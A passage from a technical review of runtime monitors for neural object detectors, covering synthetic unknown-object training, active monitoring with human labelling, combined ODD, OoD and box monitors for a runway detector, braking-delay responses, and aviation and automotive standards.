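| RoadAnomaly | 731 | 445 (6,772) | 291 (2,359) | 419 (1,222) |
| LostAndFound | 1,928 | 553 (3,932) | 334 (921) | 1,245 (2,565) |

SynOE-OD found 85% of the objects in RoadObstacle, compared with 3% for VOS. These objects are real, although the detector was trained only on synthetic ones. RoadAnomaly is harder, partly because its pictures come from the web and include dense groups such as flocks of sheep. The training images contain at most three synthetic objects each.

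The false reports are a problem for a car. They make up half of SynOE-OD's reports on RoadObstacle, two thirds on LostAndFound and three quarters on RoadAnomaly. A stricter confidence threshold would remove some of them, but also some reports of real obstacles.

The additional class also makes the detector slightly worse on known objects. In one comparison, the mAP fell from 40.8 to 38.8. Bicycles and trailers, both rare classes, lost 3.5 and 3.2 points, while cars lost only 1.2. The generator had removed some bicycle and trailer training examples by painting over them. Using a quarter of the synthetic images kept most of the benefit, with an AP of 46.4 on RoadObstacle instead of 48.7, and lowered the mAP on known objects by only 0.4 points.

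Twenty of the 90 listed objects also occur in the test sets, so the detector might have learned only those. To check this, Ilyas and colleagues removed the 20 from training, and the AP on RoadObstacle fell from 48.7 to 47.2. Removing 20 objects that don't occur in the test sets instead lowered it to 48.3. The detector therefore learned something more general than the list, at least for obstacles on a road.

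Neither group tested the other's method. He and colleagues count wrong detections in pictures without known objects, while Ilyas and colleagues count the unknown objects that the detector finds in street scenes. For a car, the additional class addresses the more dangerous error, because the car can still brake for an object that the detector reports as unknown.

### When engineers may not change the detector

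Retraining a detector may be ruled out once an authority has certified it. Dario and colleagues assume this in their work on aircraft. In their setting, a monitor may read the network's inputs, internal values and outputs, but may not modify the network.

As with VOS, engineers would have to repeat their tests on the retrained detector. They would also have to rebuild the boxes if the feature vectors change, and redo any assume-guarantee proof that involves the changed layers. For Faster R-CNN, He and colleagues kept the backbone fixed and changed only the later parts. A box monitor that reads the backbone could use the same boxes, but BAM reads the fully connected layers, which change.

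The objection matters little during development, when engineers can include proximal or synthetic objects in the training data from the start. It matters most for repairs after release. He et al. varied the number of horse images used to correct a detector that mistook horses for pedestrians. Hallucinations fell by more than 60% with 64 images and by more than 80% with 200. The repair takes little data, but the detector may need a new approval before it can return to the road.

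### Active monitoring

Lukina and colleagues use what they call active monitoring, which leaves the original network in place and lets an adapted copy learn from the monitor's alarms. The monitor uses the distance described earlier, which measures how far a box would have to stretch to contain a feature vector. Each class has its own threshold, initially 1.

For each input, the framework works as follows:

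1. The network predicts a class, and the monitor computes the distance for that class. If it is within the threshold, the monitor accepts the prediction.
2. Otherwise, a person sees the input and the distance and provides the correct class. The framework adds the labelled input to its dataset.
3. If the network was right, the alarm was false. Once fewer than 90% of the monitor's alarms are correct, the framework updates the cluster centres and raises the threshold for that class.
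4. If the network was wrong, the framework checks whether it has enough examples of a new class. If so, it retrains the copy with an output for that class and builds a monitor for it. It also retrains the copy if its performance drops too far.

The new threshold after a false alarm is

t + (d − t) × m / s

where t is the old threshold, d is the distance of the rejected input, s is the number of labelled examples of the class, and m is the number of examples needed to learn a new class. For MNIST, m is 300. Suppose the threshold is 1 and the monitor wrongly rejects a digit at distance 1.6. If the class has 6,000 examples, the threshold rises to 1.03. If the class is new and has only 300, it rises to 1.6. The monitor therefore adjusts quickly for a class it knows little about and slowly for a familiar one.

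Lukina and colleagues started with about half the classes of each dataset and limited questions to 5% of the data, or 10% for EMNIST, a set of handwritten letters and digits. The table shows the share of alarms that were correct, averaged over five runs. All the monitors used the same framework, but only the adaptive one changed its thresholds.

| Dataset | Questions allowed | Adaptive monitor | Yes-or-no boxes | Softmax confidence |
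|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3,000 | 81% | 60% | 71% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 3,000 | 74% | 54% | 70% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,500 | 75% | 61% | 53% |
| GTSRB | 1,960 | 67% | 70% | 75% |
| EMNIST | 11,280 | 81% | 71% | 69% |

The adaptive monitor was best on four of the five datasets. On the fifth, GTSRB (traffic signs), both other monitors were more precise. The adaptive monitor also used the person's time better, because it needed their input less often as it learned.

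Fewer alarms can mean more misses. On EMNIST, the copy with the adaptive monitor learned 42 of the 47 classes, while the copies with the other monitors learned all 47. Lukina and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and prefer fewer false alarms. The framework can't measure misses during use because the person labels only rejected inputs, so nobody corrects the mistake when an unknown object falls inside a box. An engineer could reduce this problem by having the person also label a small random sample of accepted inputs.

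The adapted networks were sometimes much less accurate than networks trained on all the classes from the start. On CIFAR-10, the adapted network classified 54% of the test images correctly, compared with 79% for the network trained on all the classes. On MNIST, the gap was much smaller, with 97% for the adapted network and 99% for the other.

Retraining also takes time. On an ordinary processor, it took 26 seconds for the MNIST network and 59 seconds for its monitor. For CIFAR-10, it took about 4 minutes for the network and 41 minutes for the monitor. Lukina and colleagues average this time over all the inputs and conclude that the framework can run in real time, but a single 41-minute update is too long for a use such as driving. They suggest postponing such updates in time-critical uses.

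The experiments also assume that the person answers immediately and is always right. Neither assumption is realistic for a moving car. A manufacturer could instead record rejected detections, have people label them after the drive, and send out an updated monitor. The original network would stay unchanged, but the new monitor would need testing too, since the car's safety depends on it.

In an extended version from 2023, Kueffner, Lukina and colleagues add a way to retrain the network before use that helps the monitor detect more without reducing the network's accuracy. Retraining again raises the problem of changing a certified network.

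### Monitoring conditions, inputs and the network

A box monitor can also work alongside other monitors. Dario and colleagues divide monitors into three types according to the problem they look for.

- **Operating conditions.** The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions under which a system is meant to work. An ODD monitor checks whether they hold, for example whether an aircraft is on a normal approach path.
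- **Unusual inputs.** An OoD monitor, in their narrower sense, checks whether the input data differ from the training data, for example in brightness.
- **The network's behaviour.** An out-of-model-scope monitor reads the network's internal values or outputs and looks for signs of an error.

Box monitors belong to the third type. ODD and OoD monitors can run before the network does, so Dario and colleagues put them first and the box monitor last.

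They tested the combination on their runway detector, a small YOLO network trained on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways. The test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways.

The ODD monitor compared the aircraft's position and attitude with fixed limits. For example, the aircraft had to be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, with a roll of at most 10 degrees. The OoD monitor measured each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied its pixel values are) and amount of edges, and rejected the image if any of the four was extreme compared with the training data. The box monitor checked the logits against boxes built only from correct detections.

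An image counted as an error if the detector missed the runway, placed its rectangle too inaccurately or drew another rectangle where there was no runway. The table gives the results as percentages of all test images.

| Monitors | Errors caught | Errors missed | Good images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| OoD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Box | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
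| ODD and box | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

Together, the monitors caught about half of the errors but unnecessarily rejected nearly a third of all images. Dario and colleagues conclude that this leaves the system available too rarely for safety-critical use. They also conclude that the three types of monitor complement each other, because the combination caught almost as many errors as the three types' separate totals added together.

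That evidence is weaker than it looks, because the ODD and OoD monitors did little better than random rejection. The ODD monitor rejected 20.5% of the images and caught errors in 4.6% of all images, where rejecting the same number at random would have caught about 4.1%. The OoD monitor caught 4.1%, compared with 3.9% at random. Only the box monitor did clearly better, catching 4.0% compared with 2.1%. Even monitors that reject images at random and independently would catch more errors combined than any one of them would alone.

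The ODD monitor is still useful because it is meant to keep the system within its specified limits, even when the detector would work beyond them. But on ordinary images, the box monitor was the best of the three monitors at finding the detector's errors.

The result was reversed on corrupted images. Dario and colleagues applied five kinds of corruption at three severity levels. The table shows the results for the most severe level, again as percentages of all images.

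| Corruption | Images with errors | Caught by OoD monitor | Caught by box monitor | Good images rejected by OoD monitor | Good images rejected by box monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 60.5% | 60.5% | 20.4% | 39.5% | 9.8% |
| Defocus blur | 61.6% | 61.6% | 13.0% | 38.4% | 15.4% |
| Fog | 29.3% | 28.1% | 8.0% | 66.6% | 9.0% |
| Frosted blur | 40.7% | 28.4% | 8.3% | 43.3% | 10.4% |
| Noise | 81.6% | 81.6% | 4.7% | 18.4% | 8.5% |

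The OoD monitor rejected every image with extreme brightness, defocus blur or noise. This caught all the errors on those images, but it also switched the system off completely in those conditions. Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable because such conditions are rare.

The box monitor caught only 6% of the errors caused by severe noise. Only 36% of the images it rejected contained errors, compared with 82% of all the images, so its rejections were less likely to be justified than random ones. This is probably because noise often prevents the detector from finding the runway at all, which leaves the box monitor with nothing to check. A simple test of the whole image covers these cases, so it is a useful addition to a box monitor even if it can't recognize individual unknown objects.

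### What the system does after an alarm

The mildest response is to reject one detection and keep the rest, as BAM does. The driving software must then either delete the rejected detection's rectangle or keep it as an unknown obstacle. If the detector had reported a sofa on the road as a car, deleting the rectangle would leave the software with no record of the sofa, whereas keeping it means the vehicle can still avoid the sofa.

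A stronger response is to hand control to a person. With about one false alarm per image at the usual threshold on BDD100K, the car couldn't do this at every alarm. It would need a much stricter condition, such as alarms that persist over many frames. The driver also needs time to take over. If that takes five seconds, a car at 50 km/h travels 69 metres first, which may be acceptable when fog is building up, but not when an obstacle is 30 metres ahead.

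The third response is to brake, and here even short delays matter. A car travelling at 50 km/h and decelerating at 8 m/s² needs about 12.1 metres to stop. If an obstacle is exactly that far away, the car must brake immediately to stop in time. The table shows what happens if the car delays braking, assuming ten frames per second.

| Delay | Distance covered before braking | Speed at the obstacle |
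|---|---|---|
| None | 0 m | 0 km/h |
| 1 frame | 1.4 m | 17 km/h |
| 3 frames | 4.2 m | 29 km/h |
| 5 frames | 6.9 m | 38 km/h |
| 10 frames | more than 12.1 m | 50 km/h |

With a delay of ten frames, the car hits the obstacle before it starts braking. Part of the delay is unavoidable because the detector and BAM together take almost the full time between two frames on BDD100K.

Waiting for several alarms in a row before reacting makes false alarms rarer. If each frame had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, three consecutive frames would all be false alarms only one time in a million. Consecutive real frames resemble each other, so the improvement would be smaller. Waiting also causes misses, because a monitor that rejects an unknown object in 90% of frames, again independently, rejects it in all three frames only 73% of the time. One compromise is to slow down gently after the first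 alarm and brake hard only if the next frames confirm it.

A landing aircraft cannot stop when the monitor rejects an image. The system could ignore a single rejected image and estimate the position from earlier ones. After a longer series of rejections, the pilot would have to land without the system or abort the approach.

### What standards ask of runtime monitoring

ISO/PAS 8800 is a 2024 specification on the safety of AI in road vehicles. It covers hazards caused by faults, as well as those that arise when an AI component's output is not good enough, such as when a detector works as designed but labels a sofa as a car.

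In aviation, the current guidance is the second issue of EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, which covers systems that assist people or work with them. Torens and Gupta (2025), in *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation*, summarize the certification guidance as requiring the system to monitor environmental conditions during operation and to check whether they match the training data. An ODD monitor meets the first requirement, and an OoD monitor of the kind used in the runway experiment helps with the second. A box monitor meets neither directly, because it records how the network responds rather than measuring the conditions.

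According to Dario and colleagues, safety authorities recommend that training data represent the specified operating conditions. In the runway dataset, 7,868 of the 12,212 training images (64%) were within the limits for the approach, and Dario and colleagues removed the rest before training. Boxes built from all the images could have treated some approaches outside those limits as normal.

EASA is turning these recommendations into formal rules. Its *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* sets out the goals of the rulemaking and bases the work on the second issue of the guidance. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the agency opened its first proposal to three months of public consultation and planned a second for 2026.
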